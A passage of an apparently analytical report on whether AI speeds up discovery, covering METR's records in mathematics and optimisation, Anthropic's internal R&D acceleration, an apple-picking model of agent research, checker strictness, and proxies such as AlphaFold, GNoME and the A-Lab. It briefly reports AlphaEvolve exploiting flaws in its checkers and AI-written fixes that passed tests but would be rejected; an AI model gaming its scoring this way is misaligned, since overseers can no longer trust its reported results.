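For mathematics, METR mainly used lists of open problems that mathematicians had written in advance, so nobody could pick the problems after seeing the answers. Ben Green's list of 100 problems, many of them in number theory, had 13 dated solutions between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. In 2026, AI contributed to solving one problem on the list and half of another. The Jacobian counterexample resolved one of the 18 problems on Stephen Smale's list for the century. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, had no solutions credited to AI, and only four of its 17 solutions came after 2010.

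METR considers this weak evidence of acceleration. With totals this small, one or two results can create or remove a trend. The claims from the autumn would strengthen the case for acceleration, but mathematicians had not yet examined many of them.

Larger counts are harder to interpret. Mathematicians submitted 377 combinatorics papers to the preprint server arXiv in January 2026 and 743 in July, but a paper is not necessarily a discovery. The number of solutions to Erdős problems also rose in 2026, as did the number credited to AI. METR dated these solutions using the papers cited on a website about the problems, but the site's owner warns against treating the site as a record of how fast people solve them. The data also show a rise in 2024 that METR cannot explain, so AI may not account for all of the 2026 rise.

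### Optimisation: easy to score, but no clear acceleration

Optimisation means improving something that already works, for example by making a program faster. METR followed seven long-running efforts, and the results of these five are representative.

| Effort | Measure of progress | Record up to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model to a fixed standard | Five contributions credited to AI, a fairly small share of the progress |
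| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy | An AI system cut the 2.59-second record by about 23% |
| Stockfish | Playing strength of a chess program | About 50 rating points a year since 2013, none credited to AI |
| Gurobi | Speed of software for planning and scheduling problems | Yearly gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent | Proved limit on the work needed for very large matrices | From 2.3737 to 2.371339 in six steps after 2010, all by people |

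The other two efforts, a prize for compressing Wikipedia text and a public library of hard planning problems, showed no acceleration either.

These results are surprising because program search is designed for problems with a numerical score. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that TTT-Discover, a system that keeps training a model while it searches, beat the best known result on all five optimisation problems they attempted. Cunningham and Rush would have expected such methods to speed up optimisation as a whole, and they describe the lack of a visible effect as somewhat of a puzzle.

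One reason is that some of the seven records were never likely to move quickly. Gurobi publishes one result a year and had not yet released its 2026 figure. The matrix-multiplication exponent is the number ω such that multiplying two very large n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations. AlphaEvolve's method for 4 × 4 matrices uses 48 multiplications, and repeating it on larger blocks gives an exponent of about 2.79, which is higher than the record of 2.371339. Lowering that record requires a proof about matrices of unlimited size, which a score for any one size does not provide.

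Stockfish and the two speedruns are better tests. Each version of Stockfish plays 20,000 games against the same opponent on the same machine, so anyone can see whether a change helped. The only change to its main code that credits a language model came in July 2026 and made Stockfish 0.6% faster.

AI may have helped even if the pace stayed steady, because people working alone might otherwise have slowed down as the easy improvements ran out. METR's graphs cannot show whether this happened, since nobody knows how quickly people would have progressed without AI.

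### Money, difficulty, secrecy and records

METR offers four possible explanations for the differences between fields: spending, difficulty for language models, secrecy and the quality of the records. The details of each series help narrow these down.

Security has received a lot of money. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would donate up to $100 million in credits for its model Mythos Preview to people finding and fixing vulnerabilities. But low spending is a poor explanation for the lack of progress on nanoGPT. Jerry Tworek, an AI researcher, said people had already used a lot of tokens on it and achieved little.

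Poor records might hide an acceleration in the Erdős problems, but they are an unlikely explanation for the lack of one in Stockfish, which has some of the cleanest data in the study. Secrecy is also unlikely, because Stockfish is open-source and its contributors gain nothing by hiding a better version. Low spending or the difficulty of improving the program could each explain the result, but the public record isn't enough to tell which.

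The choice of what to count also affects the results. Cunningham and Rush needed a list of problems, a proved limit or a measure of efficiency, so they have no series for biology, chemistry or physics. Fields that have such measures are usually those where answers are easy to check. AI could therefore have sped up biology considerably without changing any of METR's graphs. Some of the clustering of AI discoveries in checkable fields may come from the same bias, because a new record is much easier to report than a better theory of a disease.

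Announcements add a different bias. In a July note on measuring AI research, METR (2026) warned that reports of AI improving algorithms favour successes and rarely show how much human effort the same result would have taken. METR's long-running series reduce this problem because they cover a whole field instead of collecting announcements.

### Progress inside AI companies

AI companies have good reason to hide some discoveries. A faster way to train a model is worth more to a company if competitors don't know about it, while a software maker usually has to disclose a vulnerability so that customers install the fix. Companies have also limited outsiders' use of their models for AI development. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5 describes measures that make the model less effective at helping people develop advanced language models.

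The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR's staff use its models for free.

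METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. An index that combines benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that different analysis methods moved the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

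METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this estimate very uncertain. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these estimates little weight because staff made them quickly in informal polls, and because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

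Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the cuts. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speedup would hurt Anthropic commercially and show others how to go faster. The missing evidence matters here because, as thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says, METR had access to Anthropic's own history of algorithmic efficiency. That history is a private version of the public optimisation records, and it could help show whether AI had sped up progress.

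A company's public report may differ from the private version. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

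The acceleration at Anthropic makes it plausible that secrecy explains part of the flat record in AI training, but this evidence is indirect. A rise in benchmark scores does not measure how many better algorithms AI found, and METR's interviews indicated that AI mostly assisted people instead of making discoveries alone. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index could also overstate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify.

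### Why an agent's improvements might run out

Four months before the study of discovery records, METR researchers Cunningham and Shetty (2026) offered a different explanation. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* compares improving an algorithm to picking apples. A person can eventually reach every apple, while an AI agent costs less but can reach only the lower ones. Running the agent for longer will clear the lower branches, but it still won't reach the upper ones.

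Their formula for the share of improvements that nobody has found yet is

share left = λ · e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of improvements that the agent can find, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements. The first part of the sum covers the improvements that the agent can find (the low apples), and both people and agents reduce it. Only people reduce the second part, which covers the rest.

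As an invented example, suppose that agents can reach 40% of the improvements and find them at rate 1, while people can reach all of them but find them at rate 0.25.

| Units of effort | Left if only agents work | Left if only people work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 78% |
| 2 | 65% | 61% |
| 4 | 61% | 37% |
| 8 | 60% | 14% |

The agents make faster progress at first, but people overtake them after about 1.5 units of effort. When the agents' effort doubles from two units to four, they find only another 4% of the improvements, and no amount of effort takes them below 60%.

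With these numbers, the best plan is to spend the first 0.69 units of effort on agents and the rest on people. After the first 0.69 units, agents have found half of the easy improvements, which make up 40% of the total, so 80% of all improvements remain. Agents would then find improvements at a rate of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 per extra unit of effort, and people at 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Beyond that point, agents would find fewer improvements per unit of effort than people would.

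The agents add less if they start after people have already put in four units, because only 37% of the improvements remain and the agents can reach only 15 of those 37 percentage points. The final result is still much better than if the agents had started at the beginning, because people have already found many of the improvements that the agents can't reach.

The model fits the flat records quite well. In it, agents cause a drop in what remains, and people then continue at the same proportional rate as before. METR looked for a lasting change of slope, so its study could easily have missed a few small drops. Stronger AI models should make improvements that earlier ones could not, causing further drops, and if companies release them often enough, these drops should merge into visibly faster progress. The lack of visible acceleration therefore suggests that any drops in the public records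 were small.

#### Testing the model against its examples

Cunningham and Shetty's examples mostly come from AI research. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, had an agent tune the training of a small language model for about two days. The agent tried around 700 changes, testing each with a training run of about five minutes, and kept about 20. Together, those 20 cut the time needed to reach the performance of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by about 11%. Most were adjustments to existing settings, and Karpathy found the agent hesitant with open-ended ideas.

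AI contributions to the nanoGPT speedrun can be compared directly with human ones. One AI system gained about 1.2% by replacing slow loops with calls to a faster library, and another gained about 0.9% by combining two operations on a graphics processor. People contributed Muon, a new way of adjusting a model during training, which cut the time by 21%. Developers have since used it for much larger models.

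Many human records were also shallow, so the comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Human contributors gained 8% by upgrading a standard software package and set another record by changing a single setting from 30 to 15. The argument also risks being circular, because Cunningham and Shetty call an improvement low-hanging if an agent can find it. The model can predict what agents will do next only if it includes a way to identify low-hanging improvements before an agent tries them.

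Some examples support the claim that the starting point matters. On AlgoTune, a benchmark for speeding up numerical programs, an agent made one program 142 times faster by replacing plain Python code with calls to a standard mathematical library. This was possible only because nobody had optimised the original. The same caution applies to Anthropic's internal test of speeding up training code. The best results rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, according to company figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. A program that can be made 52 times faster had far more room for improvement than a record that people have spent two years competing to beat.

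TTT-Discover fits this pattern less well, because it made a demanding graphics-processor program over 15% faster than the best human versions even though experts had already worked on the problem. The people who set the task described its strategy as similar to the best human ones but better executed. Agents may thus find improvements that people could have made but had not bothered to.

Cunningham and Shetty value an agent's contribution to a well-studied problem at about a week of expert work in one place and a month in another. Figures in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* provide a rough check. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% improvement in the nanoGPT speedrun, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate, the AI gains of 1.2% and 0.9% were together worth about 34 hours, a little less than a working week. Karpathy's 11% would be worth about 176 hours,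 or a month, if improvements to his project were just as hard to find. They were probably easier to find, so the one-month estimate is more doubtful.

The examples do not clearly show an agent running out of improvements. To see that, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same problem for much longer and publish its progress. Cunningham and Shetty point to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which agents progress faster than people at first and then level off, but that comparison used older models.

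#### What the model leaves out

In the model, improvements are independent, so finding one never makes another easier to find. In practice, people often find a new approach that others can refine. For example, the nanoGPT contributors adopted a way of linking layers that came from image processing, and later records built on it. Agents could do much of that refining, in which case a human discovery would let them find more improvements.

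The model also treats people and agents as separate workers. But at Anthropic, AI seems to have helped mainly by assisting researchers, which would raise the rate at which people find improvements and could produce a lasting acceleration. The model also ignores the cost and delay of experiments, although computing power for experiments is scarce even in AI research. Cunningham and Shetty suggest that agents do worse at improving the main training of large models because testing whether a change works at full scale requires long, expensive runs.

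The agents' reach may also grow quickly. Terence Tao described AI as good at solving the easiest Erdős problems, and at the time it had helped solve about fifty, while roughly six hundred remained open. Within months, OpenAI's model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of the most important Erdős problems. The apple-picking model can fit this result with a higher λ, but it gives no reason to expect such a large increase.

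Cunningham and Shetty added a simple version in which progress in AI research raises the agents' reach. Suppose an extra point of reach exposes half a point of new improvements, and each point of improvements raises the next model's reach by β points. If β is 1.5, the extra point adds 0.75 points to the next model's reach and about 0.56 to the one after that, so progress fades out. If β is 3, each gain is larger than the last, and agents can keep improving without people. The outcome depends on how many moderately difficult improvements remain to be found, which nobody knows in advance.

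### Factoring: easy to check, with no guide to the answer

Some problems have answers that are easy to check, but wrong guesses don't show a search whether it is getting closer. In a blog post on the limits of verifiability, Keles gives the example of splitting a number into its prime factors. Anyone can verify that 83 × 97 = 8,051 by multiplying, but an almost correct product is little evidence that the guessed factors are close. For example, 70 × 115 = 8,050 is off by only one, yet neither 70 nor 115 is close to 83 or 97.

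Hill climbing would therefore fail if it scored guesses by how close their product came to the target. Training a model on its successes would also be useless for the large numbers used in cryptography, because the model would almost never succeed. Keles concludes that the important property is "verifiable progress", meaning that comparing two wrong answers should give some indication of which is the better start. Players can make such comparisons between games of chess, as can programmers between two versions of a program.

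Mathematicians have developed factoring methods far faster than trying every possible divisor, and a language model could learn to carry them out or write code for them. But those methods came from number theory, and running one doesn't show that the model improved through feedback on its guesses. To factor the largest numbers quickly, the model would have to discover a new method, and checking individual factorisations gives little help with that.

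Factoring is an extreme case. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor large numbers, which is why cryptographers rely on it. Unlike an unfinished proof, a wrong pair of factors contains no steps that a model can check for itself.

### An experiment with stricter checkers

*Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), submitted to the journal *Royal Society Open Science*, reports an experiment on whether a stricter checker improves the quality of discoveries. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their hypothesis and analysis before collecting the main data.

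They used two practical problems: finding good rules for scheduling factory orders, and deciding how much computation vehicles should hand over to roadside equipment, using recorded movements of Beijing taxis. For each problem, they ran 100 sessions in which a small language model proposed 20 rules and received feedback. They paired each session with 20 random rules.

Three checkers then filtered the same proposals. The weak checker did minimal screening, the standard one applied all the problem's constraints, and the strict one added a test under unfavourable conditions. Each checker selected the accepted rule with the best score on the practice data, and the group scored that rule once on held-back data.

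The weak and standard checkers chose the same rule in all 100 scheduling sessions and in 99 of the 100 taxi sessions. The strict checker chose a different rule more often, but that rule was not reliably better.

| Problem | Sessions where the strict checker changed the choice | Sessions where the new choice was better |
|---|---|---|
| Factory scheduling | 14 | 10 |
| Computing for vehicles | 23 | 1 |

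The strict checker made no statistically significant difference to the language model's lead over random rules for scheduling, but for vehicles the lead shrank from about 0.10 to 0.06. A stricter test can also reject good candidates along with bad ones. In one session, the strict checker rejected a rule that would have scored 0.524 on the new data and chose one that scored zero.

The best random rule beat the best rule from the language model in about half the sessions. When Chen and colleagues combined the two sets of rules, the scheduling results improved significantly, which stricter checking had not achieved. The combined set did not help with the vehicle problem. Chen and colleagues thought of comparing the combined set only after seeing the data, and they have planned a separate experiment to test whether more variety among the candidates helps.

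The evidence is narrow. The language model had about half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it may have produced less varied proposals than a large model would. The group had predicted that results would improve with each step from the weak to the standard to the strict checker, but they couldn't confirm this because the weak and standard checkers almost always made the same choice. The three checkers also hardly differed in strictness. On a set of deliberately varied rules for the vehicle problem, the weak checker rejected 34.8%, the standard one 35.5% and the strict one 36.1%.

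The checkers in this comparison also only chose from a fixed set of proposals. The language model had always received its feedback from the standard checker, so the experiment does not test whether better feedback would have led to better proposals. It offers little evidence about cases like AlphaEvolve's impossible triangle curve, where repairing the checker changed what the search produced. It does illustrate that a filter cannot select a good candidate if none was proposed.

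### What else a field needs

Besides an easy way to check answers, a search most needs a way to tell which failed candidates are worth developing. A graded score can provide this, as the amount of overlap between spheres did for AlphaEvolve, and so can a model trained to rate unfinished work. Without either, easy checking helps only if correct answers are common enough to find by repeated guessing.

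The system must also be able to propose a good answer, which depends on its ability, the variety of its candidates and what people have already tried. Every new nanoGPT record has to beat all the earlier ones, so years of human work have used up many of the improvements that agents could have found. A vulnerability, however, counts whichever program it is in, so an agent with limited ability can find a great many by searching thousands of programs, even if it would struggle to improve one heavily optimised program.

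This difference may explain much of the optimisation puzzle. It suggests that a count of small speedups across thousands of neglected programs would show an acceleration that METR's seven famous problems do not. It does not explain everything, though, because AI found many flaws in OpenSSL and cURL, even though each is a single project that experts had examined for years. Current models may be better at finding security flaws than at improving chess programs, either by nature or because of how developers trained them.

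Finally, the check has to cover what people want from the answer. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study of AI-written software repairs that had passed automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of these repairs. A speed test does not show that anyone can maintain a new program, and a correct theorem may not interest anyone.

These requirements weaken the simplest form of the limit explanation, that the lack of a checker is the main thing holding AI back. Even with a fast and accurate test, a biologist would need results that showed which failures were promising, and a model that could propose something specialists had not already tried.

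## Simulators, databases and AI judges as substitutes for experiments

When experiments are slow, researchers can check an idea quickly with a *proxy*, a measurement or prediction used in place of the test that would settle the question. For example, a chemist can calculate whether a compound should be stable before anyone tries to make it. Proxies come from stored measurements, physical simulations, models trained on past experiments and the judgement of language models. All of them are sometimes wrong, and in a search through millions of candidates even a small error rate can produce many false discoveries.

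### Protein structures and a blind contest

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, which largely determine what they do. Biologists can easily read a protein's sequence from its gene, but its shape is much harder to find. Kohli, who set up the science programme at Google DeepMind, writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026) that measuring a single shape can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicts the shape from the sequence.

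The Protein Data Bank, a public archive where researchers have deposited measured protein structures since 1971, held about 170,000 by 2020. AlphaFold's developers used these structures as training examples. A high score on the same structures might only have shown that the model remembered similar proteins. CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, provided a fairer test. Its organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. Teams predict the structures, and assessors compare the predictions with the measurements.

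The first AlphaFold won a blind test of protein structure prediction in 2018 but, according to Kohli, was not accurate enough to be useful to scientists. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 typically placed atoms within about an atom's width of their measured positions. Google DeepMind has since published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Nobody has measured most of these structures, so scientists rely on the model's record in blind tests and on the confidence score it gives for each part of a structure.

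This check was cheap only because earlier researchers had already made the measurements. At $100,000 per structure, a low estimate by Kohli's account, the laboratory work behind the archive would have cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold's success fits the limit explanation, which predicts that AI will do well in slow fields mainly where people have an accurate substitute for the experiment. But it also shows that people can create such a substitute if laboratories can repeat the same kind of measurement many thousands of times. Kohli's list of open questions includes how proteins move and what they do, and measurements of movement are much scarcer than measurements of structure.

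### Replaying past weather

Weather forecasters have an even better supply of answers, because they can compare every forecast with the actual weather within days. They can also test models on past weather, using an hour-by-hour reconstruction of the world's weather back to 1940 from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Researchers give a model the conditions on a past date and compare its forecast for the next ten days with what happened. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast (2023) on weather from 1979 to 2017. In tests on later weather, it beat the centre's own physics-based forecasts on about 90% of measures, and it produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute.

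A replay can include only weather that has already happened. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all storms of categories 3 to 5 from a model's training data, and the model then underestimated category 5 storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model had some success forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere.

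### GNoME's predicted materials

In materials science, the main substitute for experiments is a simulation method called density functional theory, which approximates the behaviour of electrons to calculate a crystal's energy. A compound counts as stable if no combination of competing compounds made from the same atoms has a lower energy. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a neural network that predicts these energies much faster than the simulation does. The company used it to screen millions of possible crystals and ran the simulation on promising ones.

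Kohli reports that GNoME found 2.2 million new materials, of which 380,000 should be stable. Scientists previously knew of about 48,000 stable materials. Kohli estimates that GNoME's results were equivalent to 800 years of scientific progress, but that is true only if a predicted material counts the same as one that someone has made.

A better simulation changes some of the predictions. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (Aduru, 2026) analysed 139,541 GNoME materials whose energies Google DeepMind had recalculated with a version of the method that needs more computation. Overall, 13.0% no longer counted as stable. The share was 4.0% in one group of four-element metallic compounds and 30.7% in one group of four-element oxides, so the average is a poor guide for a laboratory choosing what to make. Aduru stresses that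 these figures measure disagreement between two calculations and don't show which one is right.

Both calculations assume a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. In a real crystal, two metals of similar size may share the same positions at random, which is called *disorder*, and the result is often a known material. A model trained on past experiments can serve as a second proxy by predicting which compounds will be disordered. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) used one that needs only the chemical formula. The model predicted disorder in 59–65% of GNoME's three-element compounds, compared with 35–39% of those in Alexandria, another database.

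GNoME's candidates also differ from the compounds chemists have made. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used another model to select GNoME structures that chemists should be able to make. Of the four-element structures it selected, 81% contain three or more metals, compared with 23% of the four-element compounds chemists have made. About 86% of those metal-rich structures include two metals similar enough in size to mix.

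### The dispute over the A-Lab

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known attempt to make predicted materials automatically, at the A-Lab in Berkeley. Robots mixed and heated powders and measured the products with X-rays. A program then judged from each X-ray pattern whether the target had formed and, if not, adjusted the recipe. The group reported making 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days.

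In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. They thought about two-thirds were known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) gives the example of MgTi₂NiO₆. In the predicted structure, each metal had its own positions, but the product looked more like a known material in which the metals are mixed.

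The A-Lab's errors came partly from its test of novelty. The group chose targets that the Materials Project, a large public database, marked as theoretical, but that database contains no disordered compounds, so the test could miss known ones. Leeman and colleagues also found the automated X-ray analysis unreliable. They argue that anyone claiming a new material must show that it fits the data better than known materials do, not only that it fits well.

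Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues in the A-Lab group later published *Author Correction* in *Nature*, explaining that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes; the other four were inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

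The two sides were partly answering different questions, because the corrected total still counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes. The robots made many of the intended compositions, but the critics were right that the paper had not shown these were new materials. The A-Lab performed real experiments, but it produced false positives because it used a database search and an automated analysis in place of an expert's judgement.

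MatterGen, an AI system that proposes crystal structures, had a similar problem. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) reports that MatterGen's developers had tried to allow for disorder, but that a later analysis concluded the example they made in the laboratory belonged to a known family of disordered materials. Chemists had first made the same material in 1971.

### A test of 34 predictions

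Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tested predicted materials more strictly in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (November 2026). They tried to make 34 three-element compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients together in an electric arc and compared ordered and disordered structures as explanations for each X-ray pattern.

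| Result | Compounds |
|---|---|
| A predicted ordered structure | 6 |
| A different ordered structure with the intended composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another solid mixture | 1 |
| Several separate materials, none of them the predicted one | 11 |
| Unidentified | 4 |

The X-rays could not rule out the predicted order in three of the ten disordered results. Chemists had already reported three of the eight ordered compounds, but the group found those reports only in a more thorough search after making the materials. By the strictest standard, three of the 34 were entirely new.

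These candidates did not come from GNoME, so the result does not give GNoME's success rate, but it does show how uncertain the underlying proxy is. Of the 31 compounds listed in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

### Why small error rates matter

If 1 candidate in 10,000 is right, a million candidates include 100 right ones and 999,900 wrong ones. If the checker accepts all 100 right ones, the share of accepted candidates that are right depends on how many wrong ones it also accepts.

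| False-positive rate | Wrong candidates accepted | Share of accepted candidates that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| One in a million | 1 | 99% |

If one candidate in 10,000 is right, a checker that accepts it and rejects 99% of the wrong ones produces a list that is still about 99% wrong. The list is useful to a laboratory that can test it, because the laboratory will need about 100 tests for each right answer instead of 10,000. At $1,000 a test, this saves about $9.9 million per discovery. A weak proxy can therefore replace most of the experiments, but the candidates it accepts must still be tested before they are counted as discoveries.

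A second check helps most if its errors differ from the first's. Two independent checks that each pass 1% of wrong candidates would together pass 0.01%, so half of the accepted candidates would be right. GNoME's two simulations are not independent, because both ignore disorder.

### Why searching harder can make the winners worse

If a pass-or-fail checker has a fixed error rate and the candidates keep coming from the same source, a longer search produces more false positives, but they make up about the same share of the accepted candidates. That share can rise with search length when the checker gives scores and the search keeps only the highest-scoring candidates.

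Suppose the best real candidate scores 10, and a proxy scores almost everything correctly but gives 12 to one bad candidate in 100,000. If researchers screen 1,000 candidates, the chance that a bad one ranks first is about 1%. With 100,000 candidates the chance is 63%, and with a million it is almost certain.

*WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design wings, gives the general formula. A candidate's proxy score is

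s = y + ε

where y is its true quality and ε is an error that averages zero over all candidates. Choosing the highest s favours large positive errors as well as high quality, so the winner is on average worse than its score suggests. The gap grows with the number of candidates and the size of the errors. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, or the winner's curse.

The winner's curse is stronger when most proposals are bad. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system one point worse, in a test whose random error has a standard deviation of one point. The test will show an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured effect will be about 1.5 points too high on average. A system that keeps every apparent improvement will therefore accept some harmful changes and record them as gains.

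A competitor can also win falsely by trying more versions of its system than its rival. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated comparisons in which each competitor tried several versions, picked the one with the best score, and reported its score on the same data. When both tried three versions, the first competitor won about 48% of the time. When it tried 50 and the other tried three, it won 94% of the time, although its system was no better.

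Researchers can remove this kind of luck by scoring the winner on new data, but that doesn't help if the search has moved outside the range of the data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight line accurately predicts past results, including those held back for testing. Yet the treatment with the highest predicted benefit has none, because the real relationship bends away from the line. Program search can make this problem worse by rewriting candidates until they exploit a flaw in the score, as AlphaEvolve did with some of its checkers.

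### What happens when a system learns from its own discoveries

The theoretical paper *NOVA* studies a system that proposes candidates, keeps those its checker accepts and retrains on them. It proves that the system will eventually find every right answer in a finite field if four conditions hold:

1. The system never loses a right answer that it has found.
2. It keeps a large enough chance of proposing each remaining right answer.
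3. The checker accepts each right answer with at least some fixed probability.
4. The checker never accepts a wrong answer.

The proof does not say how long this will take. Lean can meet the fourth condition for formal proofs, but laboratory tests and simulations generally cannot. The paper therefore calculates what happens when some wrong answers get through. If right answers are rare, the share of newly accepted candidates that are wrong is about

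δU / (rM + δU)

where M is the chance that a proposal is both right and new, U is the chance that it is wrong, and r and δ are the chances that the checker accepts a right and a wrong candidate.

M falls as the system uses up the easy discoveries. Suppose the checker accepts every correct candidate and one in a million incorrect ones. When M is 1 in 10,000, about 1% of newly accepted candidates are wrong. When M falls to one in a million, about half are wrong, although the checker has not changed. *NOVA* calls this the contamination trap.

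Retraining can make such mistakes more common, because a system that learns from a wrong answer may produce more like it. It may also repeat its early successes so often that it never finds other answers. In *NOVA*'s model, developers can prevent this by keeping each new version close to a fixed starting model. But this doesn't help with ideas that the starting model had no chance of proposing. *NOVA* suggests human guidance for those.

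The paper also estimates that if some right answers are much easier to reach than others, and their probabilities follow a certain power law, the effort needed to find D different answers grows in proportion to D^α, where α is greater than 1. When α is 2, finding twice as many answers takes four times as much effort.

*NOVA* describes its framework as stylised. It treats discoveries as separate items in a fixed set, so it leaves out new concepts and new ways of measuring things, and it assumes its checker has no delays. Its results help show which conditions matter, but they do not predict how fast biology or chemistry will progress.

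### AI judges and limited expert time

For some hypotheses, no useful database or simulation exists, so developers ask a language model to judge them. Ding and colleagues rank formal proof checkers at the top of their list of checks, followed by running code and physical measurements, with a model's opinion in the bottom group. Nine of the research systems they surveyed could repeat a cycle of research without a person. Only one of the nine had outside validation of the check inside its loop, and that system predated language-model agents.

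Language models can be fairly good at identifying which results are likely. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues (2024) showed models and neuroscientists two versions of an abstract, one with altered results. The models chose the real version about 81% of the time, and the neuroscientists about 63%.

A model that does better than experts at this task may still be an unreliable filter for rare discoveries. Suppose a judge accepted 81% of right hypotheses and 19% of wrong ones. If 1 in 10,000 hypotheses was right before screening, about 1 in 2,300 of those it accepted would be right. To measure a judge's real error rates, researchers would have to run experiments on hypotheses it ranked low as well as those it ranked high.

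When Nie and colleagues use their AI judge OSVerify to screen solutions for human experts, they first limit the share of right answers that it may reject, for example to 5%, because right answers are rare. Within that limit, they try to reject as many wrong answers as possible, an approach they call one-sided verification. The average number of candidates an expert must then read for each right one is

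1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − F))

where p is the share of candidates that are right, and R and F are the shares of wrong and right candidates that the judge rejects.

On First Proof, OSVerify rejected 58% of wrong solutions and about 5% of right ones. At those rates, if 1 in 100 candidates is right, an expert would read about 45 candidates for each right one instead of 100. If 1 in 10,000 is right, the expert would still read about 4,400 for each right one.

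OSVerify relies on the idea that confirming a specific error is easier than judging a whole solution. Nie and colleagues tested this with a standard measure of how well a judge separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same model scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when confirming specific errors. Further training of the part that confirms errors raised the share of wrong solutions rejected from 70% to 90% on university competition problems, but only from 58% to 62% on First Proof.

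The group needed solutions known to be correct to choose how strict the judge should be, and a new field may have few of these. All its tests were also in mathematics, whereas a hypothesis about a disease can be false even if its reasoning contains no mistakes.

*NOVA* focuses mainly on the risk of accepting wrong answers, because its system learns from whatever its checker accepts. One-sided verification focuses mainly on the risk of losing right answers, since OSVerify passes the candidates it accepts to an expert who can still reject them.

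### When to trust a proxy, and what it costs to find out

The best reason to trust a proxy on new candidates is that it did well in a blind test on candidates of the same kind. CASP provided such a test for protein structure prediction. Materials databases have had few, and the results vary widely with the chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe a study by Gautier's group in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed, and one by Narayan's group in which none of 15 did.

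Gautier's group worked within a single chemical family that chemists understand well. The group's six purest products were also predicted to be stable by a wide margin, at least about five times the median margin of the eight compounds that formed in the 2026 test. With a wide margin, a moderate error in the calculated energy is less likely to change whether a compound is predicted to be stable.

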